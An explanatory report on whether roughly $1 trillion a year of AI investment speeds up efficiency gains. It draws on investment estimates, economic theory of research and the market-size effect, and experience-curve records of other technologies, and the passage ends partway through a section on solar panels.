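# Whether heavy investment in AI speeds up efficiency gains

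## The claim and the size of AI investment

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized computer chips, which companies install in large numbers in data centers. Buying the chips and building and powering the data centers now costs about $1 trillion a year worldwide. Some observers expect spending on this scale to make AI much cheaper to build and use. More generally, they claim that rapid efficiency gains become more likely if AI takes a large fraction of the world's capital expenditure.

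The claim is conditional, so it can fail in two ways. AI may never take a large fraction of the world's capital expenditure, or it may do so without the efficiency gains following. AI was also getting cheaper before the present boom, so a fall in costs during the boom does not show that the boom caused it. Testing the claim means comparing how fast costs fall with how fast they would have fallen with less investment.

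### Spending and efficiency

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power supply. Research spending pays for the staff and computation used to find improvements. The two overlap because the same data center can serve several purposes. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper of the US Federal Reserve Board, distinguishes three of these purposes. Research consists of experiments with new data and algorithms, often in many small trial runs. Its aims include finding cheaper ways to train models and serve them to customers. Training builds the finished model and can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once for a leading model. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

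A capex total is therefore a poor measure of research. A company could use a new data center entirely to serve customers and learn almost nothing about how to make the next model cheaper. Research can also grow faster than capex if developers give it a larger share of their computing capacity. AI developers also lease much of that capacity from other firms, so the same chips can appear as capex in the owner's books and as a running cost in the developer's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Adding that sum to the capex of Anthropic's suppliers would count some chips twice.

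AI can become cheaper for its users through better chips, better methods and data, or thinner profit margins. Suppose a provider charges $10 for a batch of answers that costs $4 to produce. If new chips deliver twice the computation per dollar and new methods halve the computation needed, the cost falls to $1. If instead a competitor appears and the provider cuts its price to $5, the user's bill halves although nothing has become more efficient. Only the first case supports the claim, but prices alone don't show which one happened. Chip designers' profits also matter, because they are part of the cost for everyone who buys the chips.

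Researchers often combine hardware and methods in one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance). Epoch AI estimates that the computation that goes into training leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Together these rates imply fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute:

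5 (physical computation) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 15

Only the factor of three is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The factor of five combines better chips, more chips and longer training runs, and the last two only require more spending. Effective compute can therefore grow quickly even if efficiency grows slowly.

### How much the world invests in AI

The most familiar measure of AI investment is the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the few US companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run the largest networks of data centers. Analysts expect it to reach $794 billion in 2026. This figure leaves out private firms and firms outside the United States, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) describes how the bank's economists tried to correct for both problems.

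They started with the hyperscalers' capital spending and subtracted its 2022 level, because they think nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. They added other listed US companies with a stake in AI, important private companies (whose capex they attributed entirely to AI) and companies abroad, again mostly counting only spending above the 2022 level. Where they could, they removed financial leases, because the same hardware might also be counted as another company's purchase. Their estimate for 2026 is about $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9% of world GDP, including $581 billion in the United States. The economists forecast 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028, below the 2% to 5% of GDP that Goldman Sachs gives for the peaks of earlier technologies.

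The 2022 baseline is the weakest part of this method. It counts any ordinary growth in cloud computing since 2022 as AI, and it misses older budgets that companies have since redirected to AI. Goldman Sachs concedes that some assumptions are hard to verify and that some double-counting may remain. Its economists checked the estimate against the profits of companies exposed to the buildout and, separately, against government data on investment and trade. Both checks came out near $1 trillion. Their agreement supports the order of magnitude, though all three estimates come from the same team.

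Official bodies give figures that are compatible with this one or lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capex of the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and should rise by another 75% in 2026, which would take it past $700 billion. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. The two figures are consistent with each other and with a worldwide total near $1 trillion in 2026 once other companies' spending is included.

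*AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin from July (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), gives lower estimates. It puts global AI investment at $500 billion "today" and US spending on data centers and factories for computing equipment at 0.8% of GDP, compared with Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.8% for all US AI investment in 2026. The gap probably comes partly from timing, since $500 billion is closer to 2025 spending than to the 2026 forecast, and partly from what each estimate covers. National accounts don't list AI separately, so every estimate needs a rule for separating it from other computing. Epoch AI, for example, measures US data center investment by taking official spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend, then adding data center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. These estimates suggest that the world invests between half a trillion and a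 trillion dollars a year in AI, with the upper end more likely for 2026 as a whole.

AI investment is very large compared with investment in other single industries. The IEA notes that the capital expenditure of just five technology companies now exceeds world investment in oil and gas production. Investment in the world's electricity supply should come to nearly $1.6 trillion in 2026, according to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*.

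### The share of global fixed investment

The claim, however, concerns the world's total capital expenditure, which national accountants call gross fixed capital formation. IndexMundi's *Gross fixed capital formation (% of GDP)* defines this to include machinery and equipment, but also roads, railways, schools, hospitals, offices and private homes. Gross capital formation, a slightly broader measure that adds inventories and valuables, was 26.36% of world GDP in 2020, according to World Bank data reposted on IndexMundi's *World* page. Fixed investment alone is about a quarter of world GDP.

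Dividing 0.9% by a quarter gives 3.6%, and dividing it by the broader measure gives 3.4%. AI therefore accounts for roughly 3.5% of global fixed investment in 2026. Under Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2028, this share would rise to about 5.5%. With the lower BIS figure of $500 billion, the present share is under 2%.

The claim doesn't say what counts as "a large fraction", but half is a useful marker. To show how far AI investment is from that level, the table below doubles it repeatedly while holding the world economy at its 2026 size. The result depends on whether AI investment displaces other investment or adds to it, so the table shows both cases.

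| Doublings after 2026 | AI investment per year | Share if AI displaces other investment | Share if AI comes on top of other investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | $2 trillion | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | $4 trillion | 14% | 13% |
| 3 | $8 trillion | 28% | 22% |
| 4 | $16 trillion | 56% | 37% |
| 5 | $32 trillion | impossible | 54% |

If AI investment displaces other investment, four doublings would take it past half of all investment, more than the world would then be putting into housing, transport, factories and power stations outside the AI buildout. If it adds to other investment instead, passing half would take five doublings. Total investment would then have to rise from about a quarter of world GDP to more than half, leaving less than half for consumption and government services. Aldasoro and colleagues see no sign so far that business investment in the countries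 best prepared for AI has come at the expense of housing or public investment, but AI is only 3.5% of total investment, so there has been little need to cut either to make room for it.

AI investment would take about five years to double four times if it grew at 75% a year, the rate the IEA expects for the largest technology companies in 2026. Hardly anyone forecasts this. Industry participants cited by Aldasoro and colleagues expect $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, which is at most two doublings from Goldman Sachs' figure. PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026) projects that data center capex will rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to only $1.8 trillion in 2050. PwC's 25-year total is not much more than the world's fixed investment in a single year. Forecasts to 2050 could easily be much too high or too low, but these show that central expectations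 are far below the "large fraction".

Finance is one reason to expect slower growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected on its *AI data centers* page that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, the companies must borrow, sell shares or earn much more from AI. Borrowing had already increased by then. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, bond sales by AI firms roughly tripled in two years, from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025. The International Monetary Fund assumes in its October forecasts for the world economy that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

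### The growth of computing capacity

Spending is an imperfect measure of how much computing power is being added, because chips improve and prices change. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more direct measure, the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. This grew about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further during this later period, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

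These are quarterly additions. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Raw computing power may understate what the newest machines can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

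Investment is at a record level, but new capacity is growing much more slowly than in 2023. Anyone who expects heavy spending to speed up efficiency gains has to specify whether the level of investment or the growth of new capacity matters.

### How spending could raise efficiency, and what stands in the way

Companies that spend more on AI have a stronger incentive to make it efficient, which economists call the market-size effect. A method that cuts inference costs by 10% saves $10 million a year for a company that spends $100 million a year on inference and $1 billion for one that spends $10 billion, though the method may cost the same to find. The incentive depends on the level of spending, so it remains even after spending stops growing.

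Spending can also raise research input directly. More chips allow more experiments, and the revenue and capital that flow into AI pay for more researchers. How much this improves efficiency depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

The remaining route is production experience. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as the experience curve. Chipmakers may learn to waste fewer chips, builders to finish data centers sooner, and operators to leave machines idle less often.

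Research input and production experience both work through cumulative totals, so the growth of spending matters a great deal. If spending stays constant, however high it is, each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. Goldman Sachs puts cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Of that, $1 trillion falls in 2026, so the total more than doubles within the year. If investment then stayed at $1 trillion a year, the next doubling would take almost two years and the one after it more than three and a half. Dollars are only a rough stand-in for experiments run or chips made, but the same arithmetic applies to any running total.

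Scarce inputs can prevent extra spending from producing more output. When factories cannot make more advanced chips at short notice, extra spending bids up the price of the existing supply, and chip and memory prices have been rising. The BIS reports bottlenecks in electricity, advanced semiconductors and grid equipment, and the IEA adds that gas turbines have become hard to obtain in some regions. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA kept its outlook for data center electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it published in 2025, despite the surge in capex, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. Shortages can also push companies to economize, so their effect on efficiency is mixed.

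Ideas may also become harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Each further doubling of efficiency may then need more people and experiments than the last. Efficiency might, for example, double only once each time cumulative research input quadruples.

Companies may prefer to spend the money on scale rather than efficiency. A developer with twice as many chips can train a larger model by familiar methods or serve twice as many customers, and both may be more profitable than improving efficiency. Physical and effective compute then both rise, but the computation needed for a given task stays the same.

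## What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied the market-size effect since the mid-twentieth century, at first mainly by counting patents. Later models describe how research accumulates into progress. Applied to AI, they predict that a large industry will be more efficient than a small one, but that efficiency will keep improving quickly only while research keeps growing.

### The market-size effect

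The American economist Jacob Schmookler argued, most fully in a 1966 book, that demand determines much of what people invent. Most explanations of technical progress at the time began with advances in science. Schmookler (1962), in *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity*, concluded that progress depends closely on economic conditions and that markets allocate inventive effort somewhat as they allocate other resources. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, traces Schmookler's argument to two premises. The first is that many people can invent and will turn to whatever pays. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people run into the problems that need solving.

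Schmookler tested whether investment attracts invention in up to 23 American industries between 1936 and 1950. For each industry, he compared investment with the number of patents on equipment the industry could use, regardless of who invented it. An industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents, and differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patent counts between industries.

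But the sample was small and leaned toward older industries such as clothing and lumber. Scherer repeated the test with the patents that 443 large US corporations received in 1976 and early 1977, sorted by the industry that would use each invention. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54% of the variation in equipment patents. When Scherer compared percentage differences instead, an industry with twice the investment had only about 60% more patents. Investment and patents are linked, but less closely than Schmookler believed.

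Neither test shows that extra investment causes extra invention. Both compare industries, and an industry with good technical prospects may attract both investment and inventors. Schmookler found that industries with a rich base of knowledge, such as chemicals and electronics, produced more inventions for each dollar of sales. Patent counts also don't measure how far costs fell.

A simpler argument for the market-size effect is that finding a more efficient method costs the same no matter how much is spent on computing. A method that cuts computing costs by 1% saves $10 billion a year if annual spending is $1 trillion, but only $100 million if it is $10 billion. If the method costs $1 billion to find, the savings cover the research in about five weeks at the higher level of spending and in ten years at the lower.

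*A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) uses this idea, which economists call cost spreading, to explain why larger firms in an industry do more research and development (R&D) but produce fewer innovations per dollar. It shows that this pattern is what one would expect if large firms have an advantage in research, though many economists had concluded that they have none. A large firm can profit from projects whose gains would be too small to justify the cost at a small firm, and these extra projects lower its average number of innovations per R&D dollar. For AI, this implies that higher spending on computing should lead to more research and more total progress, but less progress per research dollar.

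Part of the apparent decline may also be a measurement problem. *Big firms have different incentives*, an essay on this research, points out that cost spreading pushes large firms toward improving their own production processes, and outsiders find these improvements harder to observe than new products.

The difference between process and product improvements also matters for AI. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, hypothesize that a firm can seldom sell a process improvement separately and that such an improvement brings the firm little growth, so the improvement's value depends heavily on how much the firm already produces. A cheaper way to answer the same requests fits this description well, but a cheaper way to train models fits it less well because the developer can spend the saving on a better model and win new customers with it. A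 company can therefore have a strong incentive to improve training even if its current spending is small.

### Market share and copying

A single company would save the full $10 billion a year only if it paid the entire $1 trillion bill. If ten companies split the bill equally, the same method saves each of them $1 billion a year. If the method costs $2 billion to find and each company wants its money back within a year, none of them will look for it, even though the industry as a whole would recover the cost in about ten weeks.

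Copying shrinks the reward further, because once rivals use the same method, competition tends to pass the whole saving on to customers through lower prices. If rivals need six months to catch up, a company with a tenth of the market gains roughly $500 million before its advantage disappears. A supplier that sells to the whole industry, such as a chip designer, is in a better position because it can charge every customer for part of the saving.

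The effect of competition also depends on the kind of competitor. In *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, Ceccagnoli modeled firms that try to cut costs while others imitate them, and tested the model on a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States. Imitation by rivals that also innovate discouraged research. A larger share of rivals that did not innovate encouraged it, presumably because a firm with falling costs can take sales from competitors whose costs stay the same. Research spending was proportional to firm size, as cost spreading would suggest.

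AI developers copy one another, but copying takes time and money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that before the final run that produces a finished model, developers run experiments at several scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, though in principle a company behind the leaders could skip much of this work. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, which might take three months.

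A company that invents a new AI method probably keeps its lead for months rather than years, which weakens each company's incentive to develop new methods. But copying also lowers costs across the industry, so it could either raise or lower average efficiency.

### Scarce and abundant computing

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Applied to AI, it suggests that developers should economize on computation when chips are expensive and be careless with it when chips are cheap and plentiful. The market-size effect seems to imply the reverse, since an industry with more chips has more to gain from using each one efficiently.

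Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) models both a price effect, which favors innovations for scarce inputs, and a market-size effect, which favors innovations for abundant ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another.

A shortage of computing can raise or lower the value of using it more efficiently, depending on how easily users can replace it. A 1% saving is worth 1% of the computing bill, which is the price of computing multiplied by the quantity. Suppose an industry rents 100 million hours of chip time at $10 an hour, for $1 billion in total, and a shortage then halves the supply. If users have no good substitute, they may bid the price up to $30. The bill rises to $1.5 billion, and a 1% saving is worth $15 million instead of $10 million. If they can easily switch to something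 else, the price may rise only to $15. The bill then falls to $750 million, and the same saving is worth $7.5 million.

A larger supply of chips can raise or lower the reward for efficiency, depending on how far the price falls. If supply doubles and the price falls by two thirds, total spending on chips shrinks, and so does the reward for using them efficiently. If the price falls by only a quarter, both grow.

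So far in the AI boom, the two effects have worked in the same direction. Companies are using more chips while chip prices rise, and both changes increase total spending on chips. If chip production caught up with demand, the effects would work in opposite directions, and the reward for efficiency would depend on how much more computing people bought as it became cheaper.

When a company cannot obtain more chips at any price, an efficiency gain is worth more than the chip spending it saves. A method that frees 1% of the company's machines lets it serve customers it would otherwise turn away, and it gains whatever those customers would pay. This is one reason a shortage can encourage efficiency even when the company's total spending on chips doesn't change.

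The supply of computing may also influence which improvements researchers look for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence that many advances in AI methods pay off mainly in large training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with this formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the capability of a model, A is the quality of the methods, and T is the computation used in training. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A again to 20 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better methods. In this case, better methods and larger runs have to advance together, and efficiency gains would stall soon after training computation stopped growing.

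Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep getting larger. Under a lasting shortage, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, a slowdown in spending would redirect research as well as reduce it, and the record of a boom would be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

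### Dividing a budget between research and machines

A company that could simply buy more chips should still spend part of its money on efficiency, as a short calculation shows. Let a company divide a budget B between research R and machines M. Suppose that efficiency rises as research to the power r, where r stands for the returns to research. Effective compute E is then:

E = R^r × M, where R + M = B

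Moving one dollar from machines to research raises efficiency by a proportion r/R and reduces the number of machines by a proportion 1/M. As long as the first proportion is larger, the company gains by moving more money. At the best division the two are equal:

r/R = 1/M, so R/M = r

The company should therefore spend a share r/(1 + r) of its budget on research. If r is 1, that share is half. With a budget of 100, an equal split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 units of effective compute, while a split of 40 to 60 gives 2,400. If r is 0.5, the share is a third.

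The best ratio of research to machines doesn't depend on the size of the budget. If its budget doubles, even a company that cares only about effective compute should buy twice as many machines and do twice as much research. Efficiency then rises by a factor of 2^r and effective compute by a factor of 2^(1+r). This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a boom in AI investment to raise efficiency.

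Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general rule: a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to the effect of a 1% increase in that input. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies the same logic to a developer that can trade training computation against inference computation. Over a certain range, a developer that uses ten times as much computation for training needs only roughly a tenth as much for inference to get the same performance. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore cut its total from 101 units to 20 by using 10 for each.

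Published figures allow a rough comparison with the predicted ratio. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing budget into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share was about 60% in 2025. At face value, these shares correspond to r values of 3 and 1 for OpenAI and 1.5 for Anthropic.

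The shares overstate research somewhat because they include final training runs, which count as machines in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Removing them lowers that year's ratio from 3 to about 2. The shares also leave out salaries, and including those would raise the ratio again.

A change in the returns to research could hardly cut a ratio by more than half within a year. Rapid growth in the number of customers is a more likely cause. Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite trend, with paying customers accounting for at most 38% of its computing budget in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, though the remainder includes free users and internal use as well as research. The leading developers' figures confirm that research takes a large part of their computing budgets,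 but cover too few years to show whether that part grows in step with the total.

The formula also ignores how long research stays useful and whether companies can copy it. Research done this year still helps next year, when this year's electricity and rented chip time are gone, so a patient company should spend more on research than the formula implies. But a company that can use its rivals' discoveries has less reason to pay for its own.

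### Level and growth

The budget calculation compares larger and smaller budgets at one moment. To predict how fast efficiency improves, economists use an idea production function, which relates the pace of discovery to the amount of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

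dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

In the simplest reading, A is efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, R is research input and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises that rate by only 41%, because some work is duplicated.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a constant amount of research adds the same amount to efficiency every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

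Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = δ × R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research, g_R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of efficiency. Setting them equal gives:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

In steady growth, then, efficiency improves at r times the growth rate of research input, regardless of the level of research. The level still determines how efficient AI is at any given time, because rearranging the same equation shows that efficiency is proportional to R^r, the relation used in the budget calculation. If research grows equally fast in two AI industries, but one does ten times as much of it, and r is 1, the larger industry is ten times as efficient but both improve at the same rate.

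Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers at leading AI companies that research input has grown by 0.86 log points a year since late 2022, which means it has multiplied by e^0.86, or about 2.4, each year. If λ and β both equal 1, then r equals 1, which is close to Tadepalli's central estimate for AI, and efficiency also grows about 2.4-fold a year.

The table below starts from this steady growth and follows efficiency, set to 1 at the start, under four paths for research.

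| Years later | Research keeps growing 2.4-fold a year | Research stays constant | Research doubles at once, then stays constant | Research doubles at once, then keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 25 |
| 5 | 74 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 146 |

If research stays constant, the growth rate of efficiency halves in about 1.2 years, from 2.4-fold a year to about 1.5-fold. Efficiency still improves, but after five years it is about one-fourteenth of what it would have been with growing research. Doubling research and then holding it there helps only until steady growth from the lower starting point overtakes it, after about a year and a half.

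A sudden doubling of investment, on top of its continued growth, speeds up efficiency gains only temporarily. Efficiency rises 3.7-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third, after which the pace is almost back to normal. Efficiency remains twice as high as it would otherwise have been. An investment boom could therefore produce a year or two of unusually fast gains that observers might mistake for a permanent change of pace.

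Growth halves 1/(λ × g_R) years after research stops growing, so more duplication (a lower λ) makes the slowdown more gradual. With λ at 0.5, the halving takes about 2.3 years instead of 1.2. This is because duplication also weakens the effect of research growth to begin with, so its end makes less difference.

Goldman Sachs' forecasts imply that AI investment will grow by 44% relative to world GDP in 2027 but by only 8% in 2028. If research spending followed the same path, theory would predict that efficiency gains would slow in 2028, even with spending at a new high. Better chips would lessen the slowdown because each research dollar would buy more computation. Devoting more of the existing machines to research would also help.

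The example assumes that research input stops growing when spending does. If AI systems do much of the research, however, an efficiency gain lets the same chips run more of them, so research input keeps growing without extra money. In Tadepalli's model, progress can then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, but only if the returns to efficiency research exceed 1 and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't slow down the rest of the research.

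Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the leading developers are to this point. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They calculated an increase of about 9% per point since early 2025, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report. They think this figure is probably too high, but also that the effect is getting stronger. The calculation suggests that, for now, growth in chips and staff still matters a great deal.

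### From money to research

The models use research input, meaning staff time and computation, whereas companies report spending in dollars. The two can grow at very different rates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the growth rate of research input equals the growth rate of research spending minus the growth rate of the prices of staff time and computation. If spending doubles and salaries and chip prices also double, research input stays the same.

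The best-known obstacle is the limited supply of researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes to salaries and that the number of qualified scientists responds little to pay. Using US survey data on wages, he found that increases in government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that, because part of the money went into higher pay, conventional estimates of the effects of research policy might be 30% to 50% too high.

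Companies that received no government money also had to offer the higher pay, since they were competing for the same people. Goolsbee therefore argued that public spending displaced some private research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, made a related criticism of American innovation policy, arguing that subsidies that increase the demand for scientists work only if universities train more of them.

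The same mechanism can operate when the money is private. When several AI developers expand at once, they compete for a limited number of experienced researchers. One company can grow by hiring from another, but this does not add researchers to the industry. The rapid growth in headcount at leading AI companies may therefore overstate the growth of research talent in the whole field, though some of the new staff come from other fields.

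AI research differs from the research Goolsbee studied because much of the money buys computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports from late 2025, puts Anthropic's total expenses for that year at about $9.7 billion and its spending on training models at $4.1 billion. Higher pay can absorb only the part of a research budget that goes to staff, so an AI developer should lose less of its extra money to higher pay than a typical laboratory of the 1990s did.

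Extra spending can raise the price of computation when chips are scarce, just as it can raise salaries. Suppose a developer spends one third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on computation, and doubles both. If salaries rise by 50%, the doubled payroll buys only 33% more staff time. If the price of computation rises by 20%, the doubled computing budget buys 67% more computation. Weighted by their shares of spending, these gains increase research input by about 55%, little more than half the increase in the budget. If r is 1, efficiency would eventually rise by the same percentage.

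Duplicated effort further reduces what the industry gets from its research spending. Developers that keep their methods secret often solve the same problems separately, and each pays for its own failed experiments. If two companies each spend $1 billion to find the same method, the industry has spent $2 billion on one discovery. Secrecy does, however, protect the reward for finding an improvement.

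Some of these limits may last longer than others. Chipmakers can build more factories, and newer chips usually deliver more computation per dollar, so the price of research computing should fall over several years even if it rises during a shortage. Experienced researchers take years to train, and their pay does not tend to fall in the same way. As a boom continues, staff could become the main constraint, unless developers can replace researchers with computation. Attempts to measure how easily they can do so have been inconclusive.

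## Long-run cost records of other technologies

Theory alone doesn't settle how far costs fall when an industry grows, but researchers have decades of data on cost and output for many older technologies. In most of them, costs fell as output rose, and nuclear power is the best-known exception. The causes of these declines are hard to identify, but detailed studies of solar panels and batteries attribute them more to research and larger factories than to experience on the production line.

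### The experience curve

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that factories needed less labor per airplane as they built more of the same type. Workers became familiar with the process and had better tools. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes, Wright considered only improvements in making a fixed design. Later researchers applied the idea to whole industries, including the change from one design to the next, and to all costs rather than labor alone. The usual formula for this experience curve is:

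cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here cost means the cost of one unit, a is the cost of the first unit, and b describes how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The percentage saved per doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. A product that starts at $100 then costs $80 after cumulative output doubles once and $64 after it doubles twice. After ten doublings, an increase of about a thousandfold, it costs 100 × 0.8^10 = $10.74, a fall of 89%.

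Very different industries have learning rates near 20%. *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates that launch costs per kilogram fall by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent into space, a learning rate of 21%.

The economist Kenneth Arrow turned Wright's observation into a general theory of technical progress in 1962. *A non-autonomous optimal control model of renewable energy production* explains that Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment in machines, and this version comes closest to the claim about AI. The same paper cites evidence that producers forget what they have learned when production stops. If that happened in AI, a long pause after a boom would erase some of the gains.

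### Output or the passage of time

The main alternative to the experience curve is Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, no matter how much anyone produces.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including aluminum, beer, transistors and solar panels. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. The researchers fitted each formula to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with later costs. Cumulative output gave the best forecasts, but elapsed time did almost as well. Annual output, which reflects economies of scale, was clearly worse only at short horizons. Computing technologies improved faster than most others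 but followed the same kind of curve.

One of the formulas combined cumulative output with elapsed time. It fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from outside sources of progress. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the experience curve and Moore's law usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

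The near-tie has a simple mathematical explanation, which Nagy and colleagues credit to an earlier researcher, Sahal. Suppose that cost falls at a constant rate m and that cumulative output, x, grows at a constant rate g:

cost = A × e^(−mt) and x = B × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time, t, and putting the result into the first gives:

cost = A × (x/B)^(−m/g)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, the data will fit an experience curve with b equal to m/g, even if cost depends only on time. For example, if cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to output, and cumulative output grows by 40% a year, the data will show a learning rate of about 20%. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of b were close to m/g.

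The two formulas imply very different effects from an investment boom. Suppose a boom fits two years of growth into one, so that cumulative output rises by 96% a year instead of 40%. Cost then falls by 19% a year instead of 10% if output drives it, but still by 10% if time does. Sharp changes in output would help to separate the effects of output and time, which is why economists study wartime production, but output seldom fell much in these 62 records.

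The sample probably also favors successful technologies. A technology needed at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and output to be included, and abandoned products seldom have such records.

Forecasters can use the pattern without knowing its cause. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) estimated the future costs of energy systems and found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting the benefits to the climate. They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, with a method they had tested on the past costs of more than 50 technologies. Way and colleagues point out that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewable energy.

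But these forecasts show how cheap solar power should become after a given amount of construction, if the past relationship between construction and cost holds. A good forecasting record supports that relationship, but it doesn't prove that building faster would bring the same savings sooner.

### Solar panels

Solar panels are useful for studying why costs fall because researchers know in detail how the panels changed. Their cost per watt fell 96%, from $29.07 in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012 (in 2015 dollars). The learning rate has been about 20% since the 1970s.

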